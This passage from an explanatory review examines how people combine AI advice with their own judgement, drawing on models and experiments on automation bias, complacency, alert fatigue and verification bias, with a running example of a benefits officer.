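| Would be harmed (600) | 9 | 0 | +26 |
| All (1,000) | 228 | 100 | −64 |

Decision quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. Net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor no longer spends anything on tests. The advice is perfectly accurate about what it covers, and she neither misunderstands it nor trusts it too much. But looking for severely ill patients used to help her find low-risk ones too, and she no longer has that reason to look.

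If she had continued to test the unflagged patients exactly as before, decision quality would have risen to about 0.407. Subtracting about 0.141 for the testing leaves a net value of 0.266. By her own measure, she does better to stop, but the low-risk patients would want her to continue.

Chen and colleagues chose these numbers to show that harm is possible, and they don't estimate how often it happens in hospitals. They show that small changes to the numbers would not remove the effect. Something similar could happen in a benefits office if a system flagged every fraudulent claim. Officers who read files to find fraud would also notice claimants who were entitled to more than they had asked for. If the system found the fraud for them, they might stop reading the other files and miss those claimants.

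With an entropy cost, advice can lower decision quality but never net value, so the person who receives it is never worse off. This result depends on how the model measures uncertainty. Chen and colleagues changed the measure, the mix of patients and the advice, and found a case in which decision quality fell from 1.113 to 0.863 and net value from 0.629 to 0.496. Under that measure, the same test can take more attention after the advice than before it. We therefore can't safely assume that advice helps users just because they respond to it sensibly.

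### A routine category that draws attention away

The doctor in the treatment example stops looking, but she might instead keep looking at the wrong things. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. There are three serious categories and one routine category. Correctly sorting a serious case is worth 30, and correctly sorting a routine one is worth 5. Paying attention takes extreme effort, with λ at 100, so the person doing the sorting is mostly guessing.

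Without advice, she assigns every case to one of the three serious categories and never chooses "routine", because being right about a routine case earns so little. She gets about 40% of serious cases right, a little better than if she chose among the three at random.

The AI system then tells her whether a case is probably routine or probably serious. Four-fifths of cases get the first message, and 30% of those are in fact serious. She puts 85% of the cases with this message in the routine category, so she misplaces most of the serious ones among them. The results for 1,000 cases are:

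| Cases | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious (380) | 153 | 72 |
| Routine (620) | 0 | 480 |
| All (1,000) | 153 | 552 |

Average decision quality falls only slightly, from 4.594 to 4.567, and average net value rises from 4.192 to 4.349. But the number of serious cases put in the right category falls by more than half, a loss that gains on routine cases almost make up for in the averages. The share of correct answers, which many evaluations report, rises from 15% to 55%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would think the system a great success. Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category, along with how the advice changes people's review of each one.

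Chen and colleagues prove that, with an entropy cost, the effect can arise in sorting cases into categories only if there are at least four categories and some matter more than others. The treatment example has only three states but still goes wrong because the doctor is choosing between two options rather than naming the patient's condition. Treating the wrong kind of patient can do serious harm.

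More informative advice does not always solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever some advice lowers decision quality, there is a series of increasingly informative systems for which quality first falls and then rises. In one of their examples, quality is 5.36 without advice, 4.42 with a coarse signal and 5.72 when the advice reveals everything. Quality falls with the coarse signal because it discourages the person from looking for herself but doesn't make up for what she would have found.

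Making advice easier to understand can also make decisions worse. In another example, decision quality is 3.47 when the advice takes no effort to interpret, but 3.71 when it takes so much effort that the person ignores it and investigates for herself. Making advice hard to read on purpose would be perverse, but ease of use is a poor sign that decisions have improved.

### Who bears the lost quality

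In the first example, the officer saves 2.4 units of effort per claim when she stops checking, and claimants suffer 1 extra unit of harm. Net value rises by 1.4, but this calculation combines her effort and their losses as if they belonged to the same person. A claimant who loses her housing support doesn't benefit from the effort the officer saves. In the treatment example, low-risk patients lose the most, while severely ill patients and the doctor gain.

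Chen and colleagues judge advice by decision quality because organisations often assess decisions separately from the effort behind them, and because the decision-maker often bears that effort privately. This makes sense for anyone interested in the people the decisions affect. But leaving effort out entirely would justify checking every claim for as long as another hour might find one more error, and no agency has time for that.

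The effect of skipping a check depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose the officer spends the 20 minutes checking a claim from another queue, where a check prevents 3 units of harm. That outweighs the 1 unit of harm from skipping the first check, so decision quality across the two queues improves. If the agency raises her quota instead, people waiting for a decision get one sooner, but no other checks replace the ones she skipped. Even when total harm falls, the benefits usually go to people other than the claimants who lost out.

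The models also assume that the person deciding cares fully about the result. An officer may feel only part of the harm, since many claimants never appeal and a successful appeal may go to someone else months later. Suppose she counts only half of it. With the 95% system, she then values a check at 1.5 units, less than the 2.4 it takes, so she accepts all the system's advice. Errors stay at 5%, and the total cost is 5 units per claim instead of 4.4. She is still weighing costs against benefits, but she leaves out half the harm a check prevents, and telling her to be more careful would not change that.

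### What if she misjudges the system?

All these models assume that the person knows how accurate the advice is. In Chen and colleagues' model, she knows how likely each message is in each state, and in Boyacı and colleagues' model, she knows the imperfect machine's error rates. A real officer may not know the error rate, and she can learn it reliably only by checking the advice.

Suppose she believes the system is 97% accurate when it is really 92% accurate. She doesn't check, so 8% of final decisions are wrong and the cost is 8 units per claim. If she had known the true accuracy, she would have checked, leaving 3.2% of decisions wrong at a total cost of 5.6 units. Now suppose instead that she believes a 97% accurate system is only 95% accurate. She checks every claim, leaving 1.2% of decisions wrong at a total cost of 3.6 units, compared with 3.0 if she had not checked.

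Too much trust in the machine's advice harms claimants. Too little wastes the officer's time, but it benefits claimants if it makes her check the advice. If she instead rejects good advice and relies on her own worse judgement, claimants are harmed too.

Boyacı and colleagues allow for distrust in one extension, where the person moves only part of the way from her original belief to the one that the machine's output would justify. They find that the machine improves expected accuracy at every level of trust. However, they evaluate her decisions using her own discounted beliefs, so they show that a distrustful person would expect to decide better with the machine, but not that she actually does.

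An accurate average can mislead her too. Suppose the 97% system is right on 99% of the 50 claims a day from employees but on only 87% of the 10 from self-employed people. An officer who knows only the 97% average has no reason to check any claims. But a check saves 0.6 units on an employee's claim and 7.8 on a self-employed person's, so if she knows both rates, she will check the 10 self-employed claims, which takes 200 of her 420 minutes. Then 1.7% of her final decisions will be wrong, fewer than when she checked every claim with the 95% system, and the total cost will be 2.1 units per claim.

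## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

The economic models mostly assume that people correctly combine a system's advice with what they have found out themselves. Experiments show that people often don't, but researchers have disagreed about whether people follow advice too much or too little.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. By contrast, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson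 and Moore (2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The last two findings can both be true, because Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. Someone can prefer the algorithm's advice and still give both kinds too little weight relative to her own opinion.

### How the error rate changes the verdict

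Part of the disagreement comes from how often the advice in an experiment is wrong. Suppose people making yes-or-no decisions follow 85% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. The same behaviour then gives these results for 1,000 recommendations:

| | 10% of advice is wrong | 50% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 135 | 75 |
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 300 |
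| Wrong decisions in total | 195 | 375 |
| Wrong decisions if people always followed the advice | 100 | 500 |

In the first column, where the advice is more accurate, people mostly go wrong by rejecting good advice, and would do better to follow all of it. In the second, where more of the advice is wrong, most of their mistakes come from following bad advice. A researcher who plants many errors to study how people respond to them is therefore more likely to report over-reliance than one who uses a fairly accurate real system. People may change their behaviour once they notice a high error rate, but they may not notice it in a short experiment.

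Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These averages don't show why people with a good system often do worse than the system alone. They might be rejecting its advice or putting less effort into their own judgement.

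### Weight and effort

The weight a person gives to advice is how far it moves her decision. Her effort is how much work she puts into forming her own view. A person can give a system's advice too little weight and also check it too little, so frequent overrides don't show that she is checking carefully.

Suppose a system is right about 90% of claims. A benefits officer is right 80% of the time after a quick look at a file and 95% of the time after a full reading. A wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and the extra effort of a full reading is equivalent to 4 units. But the officer believes her quick looks are right 94% of the time. She therefore thinks a full reading would prevent only 1 unit of harm on average, so she doesn't do one. When her quick look conflicts with the system, she follows her own view because she thinks it is more likely to be right.

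| What she does | Right decisions | Harm per claim | Extra effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a quick look and follows her own view | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Takes a quick look but follows the system if they disagree | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reads the file fully and follows her own view | 95% | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she overrides 26 recommendations in 100. Eight of those overrides fix an error, and 18 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Her manager might take the high override rate as a sign of vigilance, even though she never reads a file properly.

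She could halve the total cost by giving the advice its proper weight, without reading any more carefully. The quick look would then never change her decision, so it would be pointless. Reading fully would be slightly better still. Telling her only to "trust the system less" would change nothing.

### Radiologists who improved little with a good system

Radiologists are a useful test case because they are experts who form their own view of an image. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They worked with the X-ray alone or with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier predictions.

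Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's own assessment would have been more accurate than 86% of them, which means the radiologists' assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked.

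When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their assessments came no closer, on average, to those of the specialists. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists'.

The average effect was close to zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a very low probability of disease, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They hurt when they were in the uncertain middle range, or when the radiologist had already been confident that a condition was absent. A vague prediction may not help someone who combines evidence correctly, but it shouldn't make her judgement worse. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, so a collapse in effort doesn't explain the result.

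Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how people combine evidence. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated it as independent of that reading although both came from the same X-ray.

The first mistake could not have caused the harm by itself. A radiologist who gives her own evidence its proper weight but gives new evidence too little still moves in the right direction, though not far enough. If the AI changes her decision, the new decision is therefore the one that the evidence as a whole supports. Agarwal and colleagues needed the second mistake to explain why advice sometimes led radiologists away from that decision.

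### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they overlap. An officer assessing a claim makes this mistake by multiplying the odds of eligibility that each overlapping piece implies. Multiplying the odds is correct if the claimant is equally likely to be eligible or ineligible at the start and the pieces of evidence are independent.

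Suppose an officer is deciding whether to pay a claim. An unexplained deposit on the claimant's bank statement favours refusal by 4 to 1, while a letter from the claimant's employer favours payment by 8 to 1. Together they favour payment by 2 to 1, so the officer should pay. A system that has read only the bank statement then recommends refusal, also at 4 to 1. This adds no evidence, because she has already counted the deposit. But if she treats the recommendation as new evidence, she multiplies 4 by 4, gets 16 to 8 in favour of refusal, and refuses a claim she would have paid without the system.

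She has not overestimated the system's accuracy, because its advice taken alone does favour refusal by 4 to 1. If the system had used tax records she had not seen, she would have been right to give its advice full weight and refuse. To weigh the advice correctly, she therefore has to know what information the system used as well as how often it is right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes two problems with advice that repeats what a person already knows. The advice is less useful to her, and if she doesn't notice the repetition, she also counts the shared evidence twice. The framework applies this to estimating a quantity, with accuracy measured by average squared error. The person averages her prior knowledge, her own evidence and the advice, giving more weight to whatever is more precise.

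Take a case where all three are equally precise, and set the error from prior knowledge alone at 1. With her own evidence added, the error falls to 1/2. Independent advice would reduce it further, to 1/3. If the advice merely repeats her own evidence and she doesn't realise it, the framework's decision rule gives:

1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

That is worse than having no advice. She should move halfway from her prior estimate towards the evidence, but she moves two-thirds of the way because she thinks she has two separate pieces of it. In this example, advice does harm once the correlation between her errors and the system's exceeds 0.75. Below that, she gains from the advice even though she misunderstands it.

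Distrust of the system can partly cancel the mistake. Suppose the officer gives the system's odds of 4 to 1 only a quarter of their proper weight. This means taking the fourth root, so the advice counts as about 1.4 to 1. She then weighs 5.7 for refusal against 8 for payment, so she pays. Training her to give the system its full weight would make her wrongly refuse again, unless it also taught her about the overlap.

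In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Bennouna (2026) shows that the level of trust that produces the most accurate decisions can depend on where an organisation uses a system. A person who neglects the overlap between her own information and the AI's can also become less accurate when she gets a more capable AI. Bennouna estimated trust and awareness of overlap separately by comparing how the same people worked with different AI systems. His data came from ChatBench, a set of records of people answering questions with a chatbot. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

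People can evidently gain a great deal from advice even when they undervalue it. Bennouna estimates that correcting their trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, and almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b. Those gains are small compared with the 21 points that people already get.

### Fact-checkers who overrated themselves

People may also follow advice too little because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by asking members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a probability that each statement was true, based on GPT-4o's output and adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of statements marked 70% were true. They could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger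 prize for giving accurate probabilities.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right. They would have scored 73.3% by repeating the AI's answer. The averages are close because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave even odds, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

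Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds. The second stage compared working with and without the AI's probabilities. Showing them reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which participants used outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0%. Accuracy still rose, from 68.9% to 72.3%.

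The same people therefore relied too little on the AI and did less work because of it. To find out which mattered more, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what participants would have concluded from their own research alone, then compared how they combined that conclusion with the AI's probability to how they should have. The drop in effort did little damage across all statements, lowering the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer by only about 0.1 points, though the chance fell by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated very likely false.

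Mistakes in combining the evidence reduced accuracy more. Correct weighting would have raised accuracy by about 2.2 points. Removing participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have achieved 1.7 of those points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. Their stated certainty also suggested overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

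Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same simple formula to the experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers. It gives separate weights to the AI's evidence and the person's own evidence, and the correct weight for each is 1 when the two are independent. By that standard, the radiologists mainly underweighted the AI's evidence, giving it 0.26 and their own 0.87. The fact-checkers mainly overweighted their own evidence, giving it 1.6 and the AI's 0.8.

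Suppose a system favours refusing a claim by 9 to 1, while the officer's independent reading favours paying it by 4 to 1. Each weight is an exponent on the odds, so a weight of 0.26 turns the system's 9 to 1 into about 1.8 to 1.

| Weights used | System's advice counts as | Own reading counts as | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Refuse, 69% sure |
| Radiologists' weights | 1.8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | Pay, 65% sure |
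| Fact-checkers' weights | 5.8 to 1 | 9.2 to 1 | Pay, 61% sure |

An officer who weighed evidence as either the radiologists or the fact-checkers did would overrule the system when she shouldn't. But evidence that the system is accurate would mainly help an officer who, like the radiologists, gives its advice too little weight, while one who overrates her own judgement, as the fact-checkers did, needs to learn how often she is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments also differed in task, system and design. The breakdown of the fact-checkers' errors depends on assumptions, including that all participants combined evidence in the same way.

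People are likely to lose more accuracy by underweighting advice as systems improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with web access on 5,000 of the statements, and it classified 86.4% correctly. People would get a predicted 83.0% right if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, though they might learn to defer more to a better system. Underweighting also affects which cases an organisation should leave to people.

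### Were the recruiters asleep?

The best-known experiment on effort seems to show that people can perform worse when they have better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the candidates' mathematical ability. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI system, randomly assigning them either a version that was right about 85% of the time or one that was right about 75% of the time.

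Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on each application and more often chose the candidate it recommended. They were also less accurate than recruiters with the weaker system, who improved as they went along. These effects came mainly from more experienced recruiters. He concludes that an organisation might sometimes get better results from a less accurate system, because it keeps people attentive.

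Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post, objects that this reading leaves out how well the AI would have done alone. He worked out the following figures from Dell'Acqua's regression results, on the assumption that they came from a linear model:

| Recruiters' AI system | Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
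| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

On these figures, the recruiters were about equally accurate with either system. Those with the better one lowered their accuracy by more than 10 points by departing from its advice. They must have rejected at least 10 or 11 correct recommendations in every 100, which is hard to reconcile with blindly following the system. Collins argues that they relied on it too little, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

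The drop in effort may still be real, and Collins finds the results on time and effort more convincing than those on accuracy. Like the officer who trusts a quick look too much, the recruiters may have worked less because the system was good, but not followed it enough to benefit.

He has two further reservations about the claim that better AI made recruiters less accurate. First, the claim rests on a measure that takes the recruiters' confidence into account, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Second, the recruiters read different descriptions of the two systems. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the stated accuracy could have affected how hard the recruiters worked. This evidence is too weak to justify an agency buying a worse system.

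### When the assistant supplies the answer

Radiologists and fact-checkers received a probability to weigh against their own judgement. A chatbot can instead give a finished answer before the person has formed a view. Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people then often adopt the answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender* and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the result.

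Three experiments used seven puzzles, each of which has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose to consult a chatbot. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

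In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of answers right. The 238 with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%.

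The 79.8% figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and many who gave them would have been wrong anyway. The faulty chatbot reduced accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, it reduced accuracy on those by about 27 points.

Asking the chatbot was reasonable. It was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and participants with access to it averaged about 51% correct. They also had no way of knowing that the researchers had planted so many errors. But people who accepted a wrong answer could have found the error in seconds by checking it. If the ball cost 10 cents, for example, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

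The second experiment tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people. Some had 30 seconds per puzzle and the others had no limit. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers with access to it | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | 53.9% | 49.9% |
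| Correct advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but they did not consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave still report, from a pooled analysis of all three experiments, that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. They counted a case as offloading if a person rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one. Under the time limit, the share of these cases fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which people rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 percentage points, to 13.8%.

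Most of the change therefore came from people who resisted bad advice but couldn't replace it with a correct answer in time. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may account for some of these failures. This suggests that officers in a busy office may need time to work out the right decision even after they spot a bad recommendation.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were more discerning rather than generally suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't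 show which made the difference.

The participants solved short puzzles in a single session, and probably few of them had a professional stake in the answers. Still, an officer whose system recommends refusal before she has opened the file is more like them than like a radiologist studying an X-ray, because she can accept the recommendation without first forming her own view.

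## What repeated use does to monitoring, trust and skill

Most of the experiments so far tested people over a session or two, but a benefits officer may use the same system every day for years. Over that time she may stop watching it closely, get used to dismissing its alerts, form a mistaken opinion of its accuracy and lose some of her ability to work without it.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

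The officer probably monitors the system carefully in her first week, but a few months later she may hardly check it at all. Researchers call it *complacency* when a person monitors an automated system less than she should and therefore misses its failures.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

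For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the varying one. But when monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

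People could see the failures when they had nothing else to do, but missed them when steering and fuel also needed attention and the routine's performance never changed. High accuracy can't fully explain the misses, because some of the constant routines performed poorly. An officer who handles 60 claims a day with a system that performs much the same from week to week is in a similar position, though her work differs greatly from a flight simulation.

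Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* identifies the end of a shift as one of the times when clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors.

It is less clear that over-reliance requires competing tasks. In *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found over-reliance even where people had a single task, typically a diagnostic task rather than a monitoring one, in which the system's answer was hard to verify. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested a system that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors when the system gave no alert and acted on alerts that were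 wrong. The researchers had not expected that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks would make any difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

A quiet office may therefore not be enough to protect the benefits officer. Checking a recommendation on irregular earnings may take her 20 minutes even without interruptions, whereas glancing at a warning light takes a second.

### How often should she look?

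In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, and it makes sense to look less often at those that rarely fail. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. Before calling her complacent, researchers have to work out how often she should have looked.

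Suppose the link that supplies the officer's system with tax data breaks without warning once every 50 working days on average. Looking at the link takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, and each day that a break goes unnoticed does 4 units of harm. If she looks every *T* days, a break lasts *T*/2 days on average before she finds it, so the total cost per day is about:

1/*T* + (1/50) × 4 × *T*/2.

Her average loss is lowest, at 0.4 units a day, when she looks every five days. If she looked daily, it would be 1.04. If the link becomes four times as reliable, the best interval doubles to ten days and the loss falls to 0.2 units a day.

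The user would be looking exactly as often as she should, but an experimenter who counted only the breaks the user found within a day would see the success rate halve, from 20% to 10%, and might call her complacent. That description would be fair if she looked only every 40 days, because her loss would then be 0.425 units a day, more than double the minimum she could achieve.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of benchmark to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Unlike in the tax link example, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation departed from this pattern in more harmful ways. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have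 made it less efficient.

The objection therefore changes how we should read the 1993 result but doesn't overturn it. People with constant automation did miss more failures, which matters to anyone who depends on them. But we can't tell from the detection rate alone whether they were looking too little or had too many things to look at. Telling them to look more often would help only in the first case.

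### When most alerts are false

Alerts are supposed to make constant monitoring unnecessary, since the officer can get on with other work until one appears. They do this badly when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, a figure known as its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- fraudulent claims flagged: 100 × 90% = 90;
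- honest claims flagged: 9,900 × 5% = 495;
- share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 585 = 15%.

The system classifies about 95% of claims correctly, but roughly five in six of its alerts are false because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 67% of the same system's alerts would be true. Catching every fraudulent claim would raise the share of true alerts only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of honest claims to 1% would raise it to 48%.

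Alerts can be well worth checking even when most are false. Suppose a full check exposes 60% of frauds, and paying a fraudulent claim does 100 units of harm. Checking an alert then prevents about 9 units of harm on average and takes effort equivalent to 2.4 units. Each day, the officer would get three or four alerts among her 60 claims, and checking them would take about 70 of her 420 minutes. But if the agency ran five such systems on the same queue, for income, identity, address and so on, and they rarely flagged the same claim, checking alerts would take about 350 of those minutes.

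Her experience also consists mostly of false alarms. It takes almost three days for her to receive ten alerts, and nearly a fifth of such runs contain no fraud. She may respond by lowering her estimate of how likely an alert is to indicate fraud, which is reasonable if she doesn't lower it too far. Or she may become habituated, which means that her response to a repeated signal fades when nothing follows from it. She then closes alerts before reading them, and so misses an unusual one that she would have noticed if she had only lowered her estimate.

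Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) reports that the machine often paused treatment and displayed a coded fault message. Operators could resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed". They did this routinely because the faults were frequent and had not harmed patients before.

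At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the screen of a radiation therapy machine showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. The operator pressed P to proceed. The machine had already given the patient a massive overdose. It now gave him a second one, and he died five months later.

Another safeguard on the machine had become routine. Operators originally had to retype the treatment settings at the console to check what they had set up beside the patient. When they complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the settings by pressing the Return key, so a quick series of keystrokes replaced a check that had required them to think about each number.

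Software faults, not habituation, caused the overdoses, and the machine lacked the independent hardware protection of earlier models. The operator in Tyler couldn't have prevented the first overdose, and the message gave her no useful information about what had happened. But she had learned from many harmless pauses that the right response to a fault message was to continue.

Hospitals have more recent examples of alerts that are mostly false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the system before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that 12% of its alerts were true. It also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so the low prevalence of sepsis was only part of the problem.

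Those figures imply that about 7% of patients had sepsis, as did about 5% of those the system did not flag, so doctors learned very little from the absence of an alert. The officer in the fraud example learns a great deal from it, because only about 0.1% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, and she can sensibly leave them alone. But she can't easily tell from her desk which kind of system she has. Sánchez makes the same point about clinicians, who see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a system performs across a hospital.

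People may treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. In a small eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many such cases, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

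### Learning from only some of the outcomes

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically that the officer may never get a better idea of the system's accuracy, however many cases she handles.

In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a person supervises a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than she is. For each case she decides whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, because without a biopsy nobody learns what it would have shown. She then updates her opinion of the machine from the outcomes she has seen, without allowing for those she hasn't. They call this *verification bias*.

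Suppose the officer's only action is to order an investigation, which always establishes whether a claim is fraudulent. Nobody ever looks again at the claims she leaves alone. She has one of two systems, and her own judgement is better than one and worse than the other:

| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Honest claims flagged | 5% | 10% |

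A fraudulent claim is 1.5 times as likely to set off an alert in the better system as in the worse one, so each true alert multiplies her odds that she has the better system by 1.5. An honest claim is half as likely to set off an alert in the better system, so each false alarm halves those odds.

Suppose she does have the better system, 1% of claims are fraudulent, and she starts out 99% sure that she has the better system. Over about two working days, she investigates seven alerts and finds one true and six false, which is a typical mix. Her odds of having the better system fall from 99:1 to about 2.3:1, so she is now only 70% sure.

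She doesn't investigate the honest claims that the system correctly leaves alone, so they never affect her opinion of it. Among 10,000 claims, the better system produces 9,405 of these correct results. Each is only slightly more likely with the better system than with the worse one, at 95% against 90%, but together they would outweigh the evidence from all 495 false alarms.

If her trust falls far enough, she goes by her own suspicions and investigates some claims that the system did not flag. When those turn out to be honest, she sees that the system was right about them, and her trust recovers. She starts following its alerts again, and the false alarms wear down her trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever, with the person regularly overruling a better machine but never ignoring it completely.

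The opposite mistake is possible when fraud is common. Suppose the officer uses the worse system on a queue where half the claims are fraudulent. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 300 fraudulent ones and 50 honest ones, so 86% of its alerts are true and she is impressed. It also misses 200 frauds, but she doesn't investigate those. She may become permanently convinced that it is the better system, but she may realize it is worse if its early results happen to be poor.

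With the error rates in this example, de Véricourt and Gurkan's formulas give these long-run results:

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | If the system is better than she is | If the system is worse than she is |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 9% | She never makes up her mind | She learns that it is worse |
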